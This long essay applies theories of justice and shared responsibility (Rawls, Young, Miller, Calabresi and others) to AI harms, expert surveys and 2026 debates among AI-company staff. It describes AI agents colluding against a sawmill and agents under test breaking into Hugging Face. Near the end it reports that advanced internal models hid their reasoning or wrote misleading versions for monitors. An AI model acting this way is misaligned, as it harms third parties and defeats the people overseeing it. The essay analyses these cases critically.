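Suppose a charity has $1 million. It can pay for repairs to hospital software, which would prevent ten break-ins, or campaign for a security law that would prevent 200. If the campaign has a 2% chance of success, it prevents four break-ins on average, and the repairs do more good. If the chance is 10%, it prevents 20 on average, and the campaign is better. On Murphy's view, the charity should compare the results, whereas a strict division of moral labour seems to require it to campaign in both cases.

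Rawls can avoid some of this because his theory also includes natural duties to help people in serious need and not to injure others. A follower of Rawls could choose the repairs for those reasons. *Ethos for (In)Justice* likewise holds that individuals have different duties of justice when the institutions around them fall short. Iris Marion Young holds that everyone who takes part in an unjust structure shares responsibility for changing it, which also requires more than obeying the law.

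Thomas Pogge offers another reply. He suggests that Rawls's principles are a standard for designing institutions, not instructions for anyone to obey, and that the right design depends on the society. "Keep the yearly chance of a major AI accident below one in a hundred" would be a similar standard. A regulator could aim for it, but it would give a furniture maker almost no guidance, since the firm doesn't know how many others are adding to the risk or how much.

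This explains why a regulator and a furniture maker need different rules, but it does not show that they have different reasons for caring about accidents. Murphy can accept different rules if they produce better results. So in a country with good institutions, most people would have much the same duties under his view as under Rawls's.

### Is there anything to correct?

Cohen and Murphy want individuals to do more than Rawls asks, while Robert Nozick thinks Rawls wants institutions to do too much. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick invites readers to start from whatever distribution of money they consider fair. A million fans then each pay 25 cents extra to watch the basketball star Wilt Chamberlain, who ends up $250,000 richer. The fans pay willingly, and people who stay at home keep all their money. Nozick asks how the result can be unfair if the starting point was fair and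 every step was voluntary. He adds that a government could preserve its preferred distribution only by constantly interfering with what people do.

Rawls answers that the corrections are no more intrusive than familiar taxes. The rates are public, so Chamberlain and the fans can take them into account before anyone buys a ticket. Chamberlain was entitled only to what remains of the $250,000 under rules that everyone knew. Rawls also denies that anyone can judge whether a deal is fair from the deal alone. A worker with no savings and one possible employer may sign a contract voluntarily and still have had little choice.

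The outcome of this argument matters less for AI safety. Nozick's case depends on consent, but the sawmill never agreed to bear the effects of the bargain between the two purchasing agents, and Hugging Face never agreed to take part in OpenAI's test. Nozick also allows some control of risk. He accepts that people may forbid a man with epilepsy to drive if his driving would endanger them, as long as they compensate him for the disadvantage. Someone who rejects every redistributive tax could therefore support a ban on a dangerous AI product.

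The economist Friedrich Hayek raises a different difficulty in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). He argues that most of the knowledge an economy needs is scattered among millions of people, and that no central authority could collect it. Prices convey much of this knowledge instead. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and people use less of it without having to know why.

Hayek thought that he and Rawls largely agreed. In a lecture, Lister recounts Hayek's claim that readers had overlooked Rawls's view that any distribution arising from just institutions is itself just. Lister objects that Rawls defines just institutions at least partly by how they distribute things. But Hayek was right that they both favored general rules over having officials keep track of who deserves what. Such rules can work without anyone following the fortunes of particular people.

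General rules also avoid much of Hayek's objection when the aim is safety. An official deciding which of 10,000 business uses of AI were worthwhile would need the scattered knowledge that Hayek describes, but one who requires every company to report serious accidents needs far less. The reports can also reveal a pattern across 50 companies that no single company could see. And prices can mislead, as in the sawmill's case, where timber was cheap because two agents had colluded, not because it had become plentiful.

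Hayek's warning still applies to detailed technical requirements. Developers usually know more about their own models than a regulator does, and a test prescribed by law may soon be the wrong one. But a small number of companies make the most capable models, so knowledge about those models is less scattered than knowledge about tin in Hayek's example. A regulator with the power to demand that knowledge would know which companies to ask.

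### Institutions that miss the obstacle

The political theorist Miriam Ronzoni offers a reply to Cohen that gives customs a large role without treating them as part of the basic structure. Ronzoni's *Two Concepts Of The Basic Structure, And Their Relevance To Global Justice* (2007) distinguishes two ways to judge a society's institutions. One is to list the institutions and check that each respects the right principles. The other, which Ronzoni argues for, is to work out what a society that met the principles would look like, and then ask which institutions would achieve this in the circumstances.

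Her main example is an imaginary society committed to equal opportunity for women and men. Its constitution protects equal opportunity, and its education system gives women privileged access to the training they need for important positions in public life. Anyone who inspected these two institutions would probably approve of them. But few women enter public life, because people consider it unacceptable for them.

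The women of this society were already well educated. By social convention, a good wife is a brilliant host who runs intellectually stimulating dinner parties and oversees her children's education. More schooling therefore does nothing to change the convention, and may even make women better at the role they are already confined to. Women who defy the convention need protection, so that a public career becomes more realistic, requires less sacrifice and brings less disgrace. Ronzoni concludes that the society's institutions are unjust, although neither discriminates against women.

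Cohen would call the same society unjust despite its good institutions. Ronzoni thinks the institutions are not good, because they fail to deal with the customs that hold women back. Customs can count against the basic structure without being part of it, because it has to deal with them and because laws help shape them through the behaviour they reward.

Giving every country the same institutions would be a mistake. Ronzoni describes a society that becomes more just than an otherwise similar one by adding community centres in deprived areas and state-funded night-time helplines for victims of domestic violence. A third society, where segregation and domestic violence are rare, might need neither and could spend the money on addressing whatever threatens people there.

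Suppose a government wants companies to report AI incidents. It opens a database, publishes a clear form and pays for courses on how to fill it in, but hardly any reports arrive. The engineers already knew how to describe an incident. They don't report because their colleagues see it as disloyal and their companies' lawyers worry that a report will end up as evidence in court. Another course wouldn't help, just as another school wouldn't help in Ronzoni's example. The government might do better to protect engineers from dismissal and limit how courts can use the reports. Where engineers already report freely, it could focus on analysing what they send.

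Ronzoni also argues that leaving something unregulated can itself be unjust. Before there were labour laws, workers agreed to child labour, very long hours and dangerous conditions. The legal system was still at fault for leaving employment largely unregulated, which is what reformers wanted to change. Similarly, if bargains between purchasing agents are causing serious harm, a government could not defend itself by saying that its laws do not cover them.

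Judging institutions by what they achieve is harder than checking that the required ones exist, because reasonable people may disagree for years about why women avoid public life or why engineers avoid filing reports. Ronzoni also accepts that there are limits to what institutions may demand, and does not claim to have answered everything Cohen says. A government that tried to enforce equal housework would have to monitor people at home. If it rightly refuses, the remaining inequality depends on what couples decide, and Cohen's case for an ethos still looks strong there.

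### From fair shares to safety

Rawls wrote about the distribution of rights, opportunities and wealth, but much of his reasoning also applies to accidents. Suppose ten hospitals in a region use the same AI system to read scans, and each keeps a few radiologists who can do the job without it. If the system fails at one hospital, the other nine can help. One hospital then lets its radiologists go, which is reasonable while the others still have theirs, and the rest follow one by one. The tenth decision looks much like the first, but after it nobody in the region can read a scan when the system fails. Because all ten hospitals depend on the same supplier, the system will probably fail at all of them at once.

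Each hospital's decision was safe only because of a condition that the decisions together destroyed, just as Rawls's fair agreements can together destroy the conditions that made them fair. No hospital could easily have foreseen this, since none knew the others' staffing plans. Fixing the problem once would not be enough, because hospitals open, close and change suppliers, so somebody has to keep count of the remaining radiologists and adjust the minimum.

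The standard for success is different, however. Rawls treats the distribution of wealth as a case of pure procedural justice, in which any result is fair if the rules are fair and people follow them, as in a series of fair bets. He contrasts this with a criminal trial, where the right verdict depends on whether the defendant is guilty, not on the procedure, so even a careful trial can get it wrong.

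Safety is like the trial in that following every rule doesn't guarantee the right outcome. A patient can die because of a misread scan even if the hospital complied fully. So even if Rawls is right that everyone's compliance can fully justify a distribution of income, it can never fully justify a safety system.

A single act also matters much more in AI deployment than in the distribution of wealth. No single ticket sale makes a society unequal, and if inequality grows this year, the government can raise taxes next year. But one AI release or one badly supervised agent can kill people, and no later adjustment can undo that. Many safety rules therefore have to take effect before the harm, whereas Rawls's corrections can usually come afterward.

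Individuals and firms can hand over only some of their responsibility to institutions. Suppose a regulator will accept one serious accident in a hundred years from 1,000 deployers. It could allow each of them a yearly risk of 1 in 100,000. No deployer could have worked out this figure alone, because it depends on how many others there are. If their number grows to 10,000, the same allowance will produce an accident every ten years on average, although nobody has become less careful. The regulator would have to notice this and tighten the rule.

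A firm that learns its own AI agent has a 1 in 10 chance of killing someone doesn't need a regulator's risk threshold to know that it should stop deploying the agent. Rawls's theory supports this, since the duty not to injure others applies to individuals whatever their institutions are like. Individuals can reasonably leave risks to institutions only when each risk is small and the danger comes from the total. Someone at the firm still has to look closely enough to know which kind of risk it is taking.

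Rawls also made two assumptions that fit AI poorly. First, *The Basic Structure as Subject* begins with a single, more or less self-contained society and leaves relations between societies for later. But people can download a model across a border in minutes, and a firm that dislikes one country's rules may be able to move to another. Second, Rawls was mainly concerned with changes that build up over a generation or more, which leaves time to amend a tax code, but AI safeguards need revising far sooner.

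### AI as part of the basic structure

Rawls's main work, *A Theory of Justice*, mentions technology only three times, according to Gabriel, a researcher at Google DeepMind. Gabriel tries to fill the gap by arguing that AI is becoming part of how society's basic structure works. Courts use risk scores to help decide who gets bail, welfare offices use software to decide who is eligible, and banks use it to decide who can borrow.

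In these settings AI does more than speed up an existing practice. Gabriel takes an example from the legal scholar Frank Pasquale. Engineers can study a bridge without changing it, but when a credit-scoring system labels someone a bad risk, the bank charges that person more for a loan, and the higher payments make default more likely. If many lenders rely on similar scores, their separate decisions could shut out whole groups of people.

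Gabriel gives two reasons, both from Rawls, for applying principles of justice to such systems. The systems affect whether individual choices add up to unacceptable inequality, and they deeply affect people's chances in life. Several requirements follow. People should be able to know and accept the reasons for using a system that shapes their lives, so a company's private goals don't sufficiently justify using a system that performs a public function. Privacy may need to count as a basic liberty. Fair opportunity may require measures against existing disadvantage, not just identical treatment of applicants. Any inequalities that remain should benefit the worst off.

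Although Gabriel's subject is institutions, some of the duties fall on companies. He argues that those who develop and deploy AI systems should test them in advance and explain in plain language how well they perform, because the public cannot otherwise judge whether to accept them. Companies have this moral duty even if no law imposes it.

Openness is also the part of the proposal that meets the most resistance. Companies often treat their training data and system designs as trade secrets, and the first to publish them may lose an advantage to its rivals. Rawls's theory allows private property, so it does not obviously require full disclosure. Companies could instead give an inspector confidential access, but then the public would have to trust the inspector.

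Some computer scientists apply Rawls's difference principle to a single system, trying to make the system perform as well as possible for the group it serves worst. Critics also object that this takes the principle out of its setting, and Rawls did say that it was meant for large institutions, not small-scale decisions. A bank could meet the target with its loan software while closing every branch in a poor district. Gabriel mostly avoids this mistake because he considers how the software affects the wider system of credit, welfare or justice.

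His framework is less helpful with accidents. A chatbot that gave everyone the same dangerous medical advice would treat them equally, and its main fault would be the danger. It is also unclear how far the framework reaches beyond courts, banks and welfare offices. The furniture maker's purchasing agent has little effect on most people's chances in life. Thousands of such agents might together distort the timber market enough to ruin small sawmills, but nobody would know without examining many firms' agents at once.

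## How is responsibility divided among many contributors?

If thousands of purchasing agents together ruined the small sawmills in a region, each furniture maker could truthfully say that its own agent had made hardly any difference. People could ask who is to blame for the closures or who should prevent more, and the answers can differ. Blame concerns what someone has already done, while forward-looking responsibility is a duty to bring about or prevent something, which a person can have without having done anything wrong.

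Himmelreich and Lim, in *AI and Structural Injustice*, use a glass of water to explain the difference between deserving blame and having to pay for damage. Someone who angrily pours the water over your laptop deserves blame and must pay for the damage. Someone who spills it through no fault of their own doesn't deserve blame but may still have to pay, because they caused the damage.

Someone can have a duty to address a harm they did not cause. A lifeguard, for example, has to help a struggling swimmer whom somebody else pushed in. So even when nobody is to blame for a harm, it may be possible to say who should prevent the next one. Himmelreich and Lim think people overlook this when they conclude that nobody is responsible for injustices that well-meaning people produce together. They also reject the view that only the state is responsible, because large technology companies and billionaires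 shape AI too.

### Many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980) described the problem of many hands in government. So many officials contribute to a policy, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible for it. One common response is to blame whoever is at the top, who may have known nothing about it. Another is to blame the whole group, which treats an official who objected the same as one who insisted on the policy. Thompson thinks both distort the idea of responsibility, and prefers to ask whether each person helped cause the result and whether they acted willingly. Officials have typical excuses on both points, some of which remove responsibility while others only reduce it.

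Suppose five managers vote on whether to release an AI agent, and three votes are enough. All five vote yes, and the agent causes an accident. Each manager can say that the release would have gone ahead without their vote. If that excused them, none of the five would be responsible for a decision they all made. It seems better to ask whether each manager knowingly supported the release.

People can also be at fault for their own contributions to an accident without anyone being at fault for the accident as a whole. For example, one manager may be at fault for hiding a bad test result and another for not asking about it. The victim may find this almost as frustrating as having nobody to blame.

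Computers add further obstacles. In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to accountability in computing, which Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) revisit for machine learning. The purchasing agents could run into all of them:

- Many hands: the developer trained the model, a platform hosted it and the furniture maker retrained it, so each can point to the others.
- Bugs: the furniture maker calls the deal a glitch, and says that all software has those.
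- The computer as scapegoat: the furniture maker says that the agent made the deal, as if it were a disobedient employee.
- Ownership without liability: the developer keeps its rights in the model, while the licence denies any responsibility for what the model does.

One of Nissenbaum's cases was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. Its manufacturer had replaced the physical safety devices of earlier machines with software that contained errors. Operators were used to frequent error messages and could often continue treatment by pressing a key. When hospitals reported injuries, the manufacturer at first told them that the machine could not have caused an overdose. The number of people involved made the blame harder to divide but did not remove it.

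### Do learning machines leave nobody to blame?

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines create a responsibility gap. People usually hold a machine's manufacturer or operator responsible because one of them can control what it does. But a machine that learns may behave in ways neither could predict. It would then be unfair to blame either of them, and there would be no point in blaming the machine.

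*Responsibility for Killer Robots* (Himmelreich, 2019) disputes the claim that autonomous weapons create a responsibility gap. The argument for a gap assumes that a commander has no control over whether an autonomous weapon causes harm. Himmelreich replies that being in command can give the commander enough control to be responsible, even if the weapon selects its own targets.

The same reasoning applies to many deployers. For example, a furniture maker decides whether to use an agent, what to tell it and whom it may contact. The firm cannot predict every message, but it can foresee that an agent told to find the lowest price might make a deal with a rival's agent if the two can talk. A company that knowingly uses an unpredictable agent can also be asked to defend that choice.

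However, the firm is to blame only if it had control and could also have known about the danger. If the developer had hidden a serious flaw in the model, a furniture maker with ten employees could hardly have found it, and the developer would be at fault. If the developer couldn't have known about the flaw either, there may be nobody to blame.

The gap seems to exist, but it is narrower than Matthias suggests. It consists mainly of harms that nobody could reasonably have foreseen, and it should shrink as companies publish more about what has gone wrong. After the break-in at Hugging Face, a developer can't claim to be surprised that agents under test may attack outsiders. Even where the gap remains, somebody can still have a duty to switch the agent off, compensate the victim and prevent a repetition, but deciding who has that duty is the harder problem.

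### Young: everyone who takes part

Iris Marion Young's answer in *Responsibility for Justice* (2011) begins with an imaginary single mother, Sandy, who has to leave her apartment because a developer has bought the building. She can't afford to live near her job, so she finds a place 45 minutes away and buys a car to get to work. The new landlord asks for three months' rent in advance, which Sandy can't pay because she spent her savings on the car, and she and her children may become homeless. The landlords, the property developer and the bank staff may all have obeyed the law and treated her decently.

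Young thinks it is usually a mistake to look for a culprit in such cases. On her social connection model, everyone whose actions contribute to an unjust process shares responsibility for changing it, and they fulfil this responsibility by working together. She offers four considerations to help people decide how much to do:

- Power: a large clothing brand can change conditions in its suppliers' factories more easily than a shopper can.
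- Privilege: people who benefit from an injustice have more reason to help correct it, and can often afford to.
- Interest: victims have the most to gain from change and often understand the problem best, so they share the responsibility too.
- Collective ability: a union, church or trade association that is already organised can act sooner than scattered individuals.

The model suits harms that have many ordinary causes. Himmelreich and Lim describe an algorithm that hospitals used to select patients for extra care. It measured need by medical spending. But the American health system spends less on Black patients than on white patients with the same needs, so the algorithm underestimated Black patients' needs. Possible reasons for the lower spending include distance from clinics, doctors' assumptions about Black patients and patients' distrust of the medical system. Blaming one programmer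 would leave most of these problems in place, while hospitals, software companies and health authorities could each address some of them.

The main objection is that a duty shared by everyone binds nobody in particular. If 1,000 furniture makers share a duty to set up a way of detecting collusion between agents, each can wait for the other 999. Young agrees with Hannah Arendt that where all are guilty, nobody is, because the point of finding someone guilty is to single them out. But she thinks responsibility for the future is different, because each person has it personally, although nobody has it alone. The four considerations help each person see where to start, and others may criticise those who do too little.

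Martha Nussbaum was not fully satisfied with this. In her foreword to the book, she argues that people who have a duty and fail to carry it out must at some point be to blame for that failure. Otherwise they can keep putting the work off without ever having done anything wrong.

Nussbaum seems right that actors can be blamed for neglecting a duty, and such blame is compatible with most of what Young wanted. But blaming a furniture maker for doing too little is fair only if someone can say what its share was. The duty becomes much firmer once, for example, the trade association has asked each member to pay $500 by June for a shared monitoring service. Young explains why the members should agree, but her model doesn't by itself create the association or set the amount and deadline, and the companies that benefit most from vague duties have little reason to do so.

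### Miller: whoever has a connection to the victim

David Miller uses the term "remedial responsibility" for the duty to put things right for a person in trouble. In *National Responsibility and Global Justice* (2007), he lists six connections that can give somebody this duty. They may be morally at fault, or have brought about the harm through their own choices without being at fault. They may have caused it in some more accidental way, or benefited from it. They may be able to help, or belong to the same community as the victim.

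Miller doesn't rank these connections in a fixed order. If only one party has any connection to the victim, that party should help. If several do, people have to judge whose connection is strongest.

This has the advantage that the duty remains even if the most obvious candidate to bear it is gone. If the furniture maker that proposed the deal has gone bankrupt, the duty can still fall on the other one, which profited from the cheap timber. The duties can also be split. A payment company might freeze the two firms' purchases today because it is able to, and the furniture makers might bear the costs later because they made the agreement.

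People can disagree widely about how strong a connection is. A wealthy developer has a weak causal connection to the sawmill's loss but could easily pay for it, while a small furniture maker has a strong causal connection and very little money. Miller relies on people's moral intuitions to settle such cases. That may be the best anyone can do in ethics, but in a real dispute each party would emphasise whichever connection made someone else responsible.

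### Persson and Hedlund: borrowing from climate ethics

Philosophers have debated for decades who should reduce greenhouse gas emissions and who should pay for adaptation. In *The future of AI in our hands*, Persson and Hedlund (2021) apply five principles from that debate to guiding AI in a good direction. They consider individuals, companies and governments together, although they doubt that organisations are responsible in the same deep sense as people.

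Assigning responsibility by effectiveness gives more of it to big companies, influential international organisations and the governments of rich countries, because they can achieve the most. The principle of ability has a similar result, since nobody can have a duty to do the impossible. But people can acquire new abilities, so if there are good reasons for a group to take part in decisions about AI, others may have a duty to help its members learn enough to do so.

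In climate ethics, desert often means that those who caused a problem should fix it. Persson and Hedlund focus on AI's future development, so they consider who is creating risks and possible benefits now. This gives a larger share of responsibility to those who build AI or apply it in their work.

Contributors can hardly share responsibility equally when their knowledge, money and power are so unequal. But spreading the benefits and dangers of AI more equally is a reasonable aim, and it will probably require a wider range of people to take part in decisions.

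Persson and Hedlund's most distinctive argument concerns need, which they define as vulnerability to the effects of AI. They hesitate to assign vulnerable people less responsibility for AI, as climate ethicists often do for the poor, because they think responsibility should bring influence with it. It would be absurd for an organisation's members to make the board responsible for finances while forbidding it to make financial decisions. By the same reasoning, if vulnerable people have no responsibility for how AI develops, the powerful may use that as an excuse to ignore them.

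This warning is useful, but it could be turned against the people it is meant to help. A government could require sawmills to watch for collusion without giving them access to any messages, and then criticise them for missing it. By Persson and Hedlund's reasoning, a government that imposes this duty would also have to provide the access.

Linking duty to influence also risks giving more influence to companies that already have a great deal. If the most able companies have the most responsibility, they should apparently have the most influence too. Persson and Hedlund acknowledge this danger. They don't say which principle should prevail when two conflict, since they set out to test whether the principles apply to AI, not to rank them.

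### Calabresi: whoever can prevent it most cheaply

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi used economics to argue that accident law should be just and should also reduce the total cost of accidents and their prevention. One way to reduce that cost is to make the party that could avoid an accident most cheaply pay for it, even if it was not at fault. That party will then take precautions whenever they cost less than the harm they would prevent.

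Suppose the secret deal would cost the sawmill $40,000 a year. One of the furniture makers could prevent it by paying $2,000 a year for software that checks its agent's messages. The sawmill could pay someone $15,000 a year to investigate suspicious prices. The developer could spend $300,000 a year on training its models to refuse such deals. The furniture maker is the cheapest avoider here.

But if 1,000 firms use the developer's models, its safeguard costs only $300 per firm, so the developer becomes the cheapest avoider. That may change if the models are open-weight and the firms retrain them. If the refusals remain in only 100 of the 1,000 copies, the developer is paying $3,000 for each copy that stays safe, and it would be cheaper for the furniture makers to check the messages.

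This rule's great strength is that it favors the most cost-effective precaution. It also makes clear who is responsible when nobody is to blame. But it requires figures that nobody may have, especially for new kinds of accident, and it is harder to apply when safety requires several parties to act together.

It can also seem unfair. If the sawmill could protect itself for $1,000, the cheapest solution would be to leave it with the loss, even though it did nothing wrong and the furniture makers profited. Calabresi accepted that justice can rule out a solution that would otherwise save money, and this looks like a case where it should.

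### Who owes the sawmill what

The table applies the four approaches to the sawmill's case. The judgments are approximate, since none of the five authors discussed it.

| Party | Young: social connection | Miller: connection to the victim | Persson and Hedlund: five principles | Calabresi: cheapest avoider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Furniture makers | Large share: they control the agents and profit from cheap timber | Largest share: they brought about the loss and benefited | Large share: they created the risk and can reduce it | Usually, since checking messages is cheap |
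| Model developer | Some: it has power over future models | Weak connection, but it may be able to pay | Large share: it creates risk and has the most expertise | Only if one safeguard protects many firms and survives retraining |
| Hosting platform | Some, through its terms of service | Weak connection | Small share: it has little ability to help | Unlikely, since it can't see the messages |
| Sawmill | Some: it has an interest in change and can organise with other sawmills | None: others owe it a remedy | Some, if it also gets influence and help | Only if it can detect the deal more cheaply than the others |
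| Competition authority | Large share: it has power and is already organised | Some: it can help and serves the same community | Large share: it can act effectively | Possibly, for patterns that appear only across many firms |

The furniture makers have a substantial duty in every column. They followed their own rules and may not deserve much blame, but the agents were theirs and they could have read the messages. This matters because a furniture maker might otherwise argue that, with so many contributors, it had no duty.

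The approaches differ most on the sawmill. Young would encourage it to join other sawmills in demanding change, and by Persson and Hedlund's reasoning it would have a say in the solution. Miller would mainly ask who should compensate it. Under Calabresi's rule, it could be left with the loss if it were the cheapest avoider. The approaches also differ on the developer, since a party with only a weak connection to this victim may still be able to prevent 1,000 similar deals at the lowest cost.

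Some of the disagreement arises because the four approaches address different problems. Miller's approach is best suited to repairing past harm, and Calabresi's to choosing a precaution against the next accident. Young is more concerned with changing the conditions that produce harm, while Persson and Hedlund consider who should take part in decisions about AI as a whole. A government could therefore make the furniture makers compensate the sawmill, require the cheapest avoider to check messages, and consult sawmills when it writes the rules.

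But first somebody has to discover the deal, and the furniture makers have little reason to look for a problem that saves them money. Somebody also needs the authority to settle disagreements about each party's share. Dividing responsibility well therefore depends on some of the same background conditions that the division is supposed to secure.

### What experts think

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) report the largest recent survey on this question in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They recruited 272 AI experts from 37 countries for three rounds of questions between September and November 2025, and 214 completed all three. After each round, the experts saw anonymous summaries of the others' ratings and reasons and could change their own answers. This procedure, the Delphi method, is meant to reduce misunderstandings and the influence of famous participants.

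The experts considered 24 risks, from discrimination to cyberattacks, but rated responsibility only for those they knew well. For each risk, they rated seven types of actor from 1 (not at all responsible) to 5 (primarily responsible). They also rated how vulnerable each actor was. The results below are median ratings.

| Actor | Responsibility | Vulnerability |
|---|---|---|
| Developers of general-purpose AI | 4–5 for nearly all risks | Typically 3–4 |
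| Governments, regulators and standards bodies | 4–5 for most risks | No overall range given |
| Providers of computing power, cloud services and data | Comparatively low | 2 for most risks |
| People affected by AI who may not use it themselves | 2–3 for most risks | 4–5 for nearly all risks |

Saeri and colleagues are less consistent about users. They report that users received at most a moderate rating for responsibility, but later describe users, deployers and infrastructure providers as having moderate to high responsibility for many risks. Users were also among the most vulnerable.

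MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the survey, calls the mismatch between vulnerability and responsibility a "responsibility gap". This differs from the problem Matthias described, because the experts did identify responsible parties. Such a mismatch is not unusual. Airline passengers, for example, are vulnerable to crashes that engineers and regulators have to prevent. Saeri and colleagues point out that aviation has compulsory standards, enforcement and liability to make the responsible parties act, while the equivalents for AI are new or missing.

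One participant argued that giving affected people responsibility could make matters worse, since they lack the power to reduce the risks. Persson and Hedlund, by contrast, worry that people without responsibility will have no influence. The two concerns are compatible if affected people have a say in the rules and others have to carry them out.

The survey also covered risks from several AI agents interacting, including collusion. The experts disagreed about whether infrastructure providers should be responsible for these risks. One expert rated the providers highly responsible because they carry messages between agents and could require each agent to prove its identity. This check would stop an impostor, but not the sawmill's two buyers, whose identities were genuine. Saeri and colleagues think more data won't settle this kind of disagreement, because it depends partly on how much weight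 people give to direct and indirect causes.

These results are better evidence of what AI risk specialists believe than of who ought to act. Some experts nominated themselves, and people who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be unusually worried about it. About 79% of those who gave a location were in North America or Europe. Only nine participants worked at a frontier AI company and 12 in government, so most assigned the heaviest duties to somebody else.

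The ratings also combined three things: whether an actor should lead, whether it has the necessary skills and resources, and how much it contributes to the harm. A developer might get a 5 because it causes a problem, and a government might get a 5 because it can solve the problem. Miller would treat these as different reasons, and they can lead to different duties. The developer might have to change its product or pay compensation, while the government might have to pass a law.

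Saeri and colleagues see a possible benefit in spreading responsibility widely, since one party's safeguards may catch what another's miss. But they warn that responsibility shared by many can end up "held by none". They conclude that developers and governments should keep the main responsibility, with others adding further protection.

They also doubt that these two will always make up for each other's failures. Competition can push developers to take fewer precautions and lobby for weaker rules, so regulation may weaken just when companies most need it. The experts estimated that, if current practices continued, competitive pressure and failures of governance each had roughly a one in six or seven chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, such as more than a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses.

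## Can individual conscientiousness suffice?

Companies and governments act through people, so even if competition leads a company to weaken its precautions and no regulator steps in, an engineer can still refuse to approve a release, and a doctor can still overrule a machine. How much safety such people can provide depends on what they can see, what they can change and what they stand to lose by acting.

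| Group | What they can see | What they can change | What they risk by acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees of AI companies | Unreleased models, test results and internal arguments, usually at one company | Their own work, and sometimes an executive's decision | Jobs, shares, careers and disputes over confidentiality |
| Professionals who deploy AI | How a system behaves in their own workplace | Its permissions, and how carefully staff check it | Missed targets and conflict with an employer that has paid for the system |
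| Users | The result in front of them | Whether to rely on it, report a fault or switch products | Mostly time and convenience |

### Employees who ask for help

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, employees of rival AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately slowing AI development. It did not ask any company to slow down yet. Experts quoted in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) said that a company that slowed down alone would risk losing ground to less cautious rivals.

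A copy of the list saved that day in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) has 1,134 names, 267 of them anonymous. By 2 August, Willison (2026) counted 1,324. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. But most employees did not sign. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces an early estimate that 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's AI staff. The estimate is rough because it uses employee numbers from LinkedIn, and people may have had reasons other than disagreement for not signing.

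A public letter can help companies coordinate by making private doubts visible. Jeff Klingner, a Google engineer, commented that coordination becomes possible once people at each company, in both the United States and China, see that the others also want to slow down. In the race models, teams hurry partly because they fear their rivals.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thought the letter was too mild. He argued that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge was likely to collapse, the authorities would close it, and nobody would begin a statement by praising the better commutes it might bring. thezvi agrees with much of this but thinks stronger wording would have attracted fewer signatures. That is probably true, so the number of signatures is weak evidence of how many employees would support an actual slowdown.

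OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, and Congressman Josh Gottheimer backed it a week later. In September, ten members of the House of Representatives urged its leaders to act, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails* (2026). The House then went into recess until after the midterm elections. At the end of November, an Axios article republished by Ya Libnan reported that there were still no new laws and no real enforcement.

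### Employees who leave

Some employees have gone further and resigned. In February 2026, several safety researchers left OpenAI and Anthropic within about a week (Barrett 2026, *AI safety shake-up*). One was Mrinank Sharma, who had led Anthropic's safeguards research team. According to NDTV's *Is AI A Danger To Humanity?*, his resignation letter described pressure to ignore what matters most.

Jacob Coxon's resignation in September attracted the most attention. Coxon had left OpenAI for Anthropic because of Anthropic's reputation for safety, signed the July letter, and resigned after four months. He told Mills (2026), in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, that he had left two months before his Anthropic shares vested, although he still held shares in OpenAI. He had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but he worried that a company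 under pressure to race would eventually have to cut corners.

Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders responded by promising a bill to pause AI development. Entrepreneur's *The Anthropic Researcher Who Quit Over AI Fears Isn't the Only One* reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon and put the chance that AI kills all humans within ten years at more than 10%. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge of public attention in the following days. But the heads of AI companies called for a slowdown in the same week, so nobody can say how much of the surge was due to one resignation.

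People who leave often say that they first tried to change things from inside. New York Magazine interviewed eight former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in October. The Chinese blog 不懂经 (2026) summarizes the interviews in *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？* and reports complaints that managers listened carefully, promised changes and then did not make them. Eight people who chose to leave are not a fair sample of the staff, because colleagues who won their arguments had less reason to go.

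### What staff reportedly fear

In late November 2026, many outlets reported that employees of OpenAI and Anthropic considered their companies' strongest models too dangerous to release. The claim comes from one Axios article, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which cites more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. These sources said that many employees no longer believed the most powerful internal models could be released safely, and that some wanted to stop training new ones.

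The sources' reason was that the most advanced internal models had sometimes hidden their reasoning or written a misleading version for the people monitoring them. Researchers often check a model by reading the reasoning it writes out before it acts. Only someone inside the company could have noticed hidden or misleading reasoning in an unreleased model. Some employees also feared that executives would put profits first.

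Later articles, such as IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*, mostly repeat the Axios account and add reactions from politicians, so they do not confirm it independently. The sources are anonymous, and two dozen people cannot show what share of thousands of employees agree with them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the account some support a few days later, when he wrote that the company had pushed back its release schedule and delayed the first stage of training its next model by six weeks. His statement confirms the delays, but not how many employees were worried or whether their worries were the cause.

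Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, since the company also has to be careful when training the model and using it internally. A conscientious engineer who helps stop a public release may feel that the danger is over, while colleagues keep using the model to build its successor.

### What whistleblower law protects

Thirteen current and former employees of leading AI companies complained in 2024 that confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing concerns to anyone except the companies that might be causing the problem, The Hill reported. The law has improved since then, at least in California.

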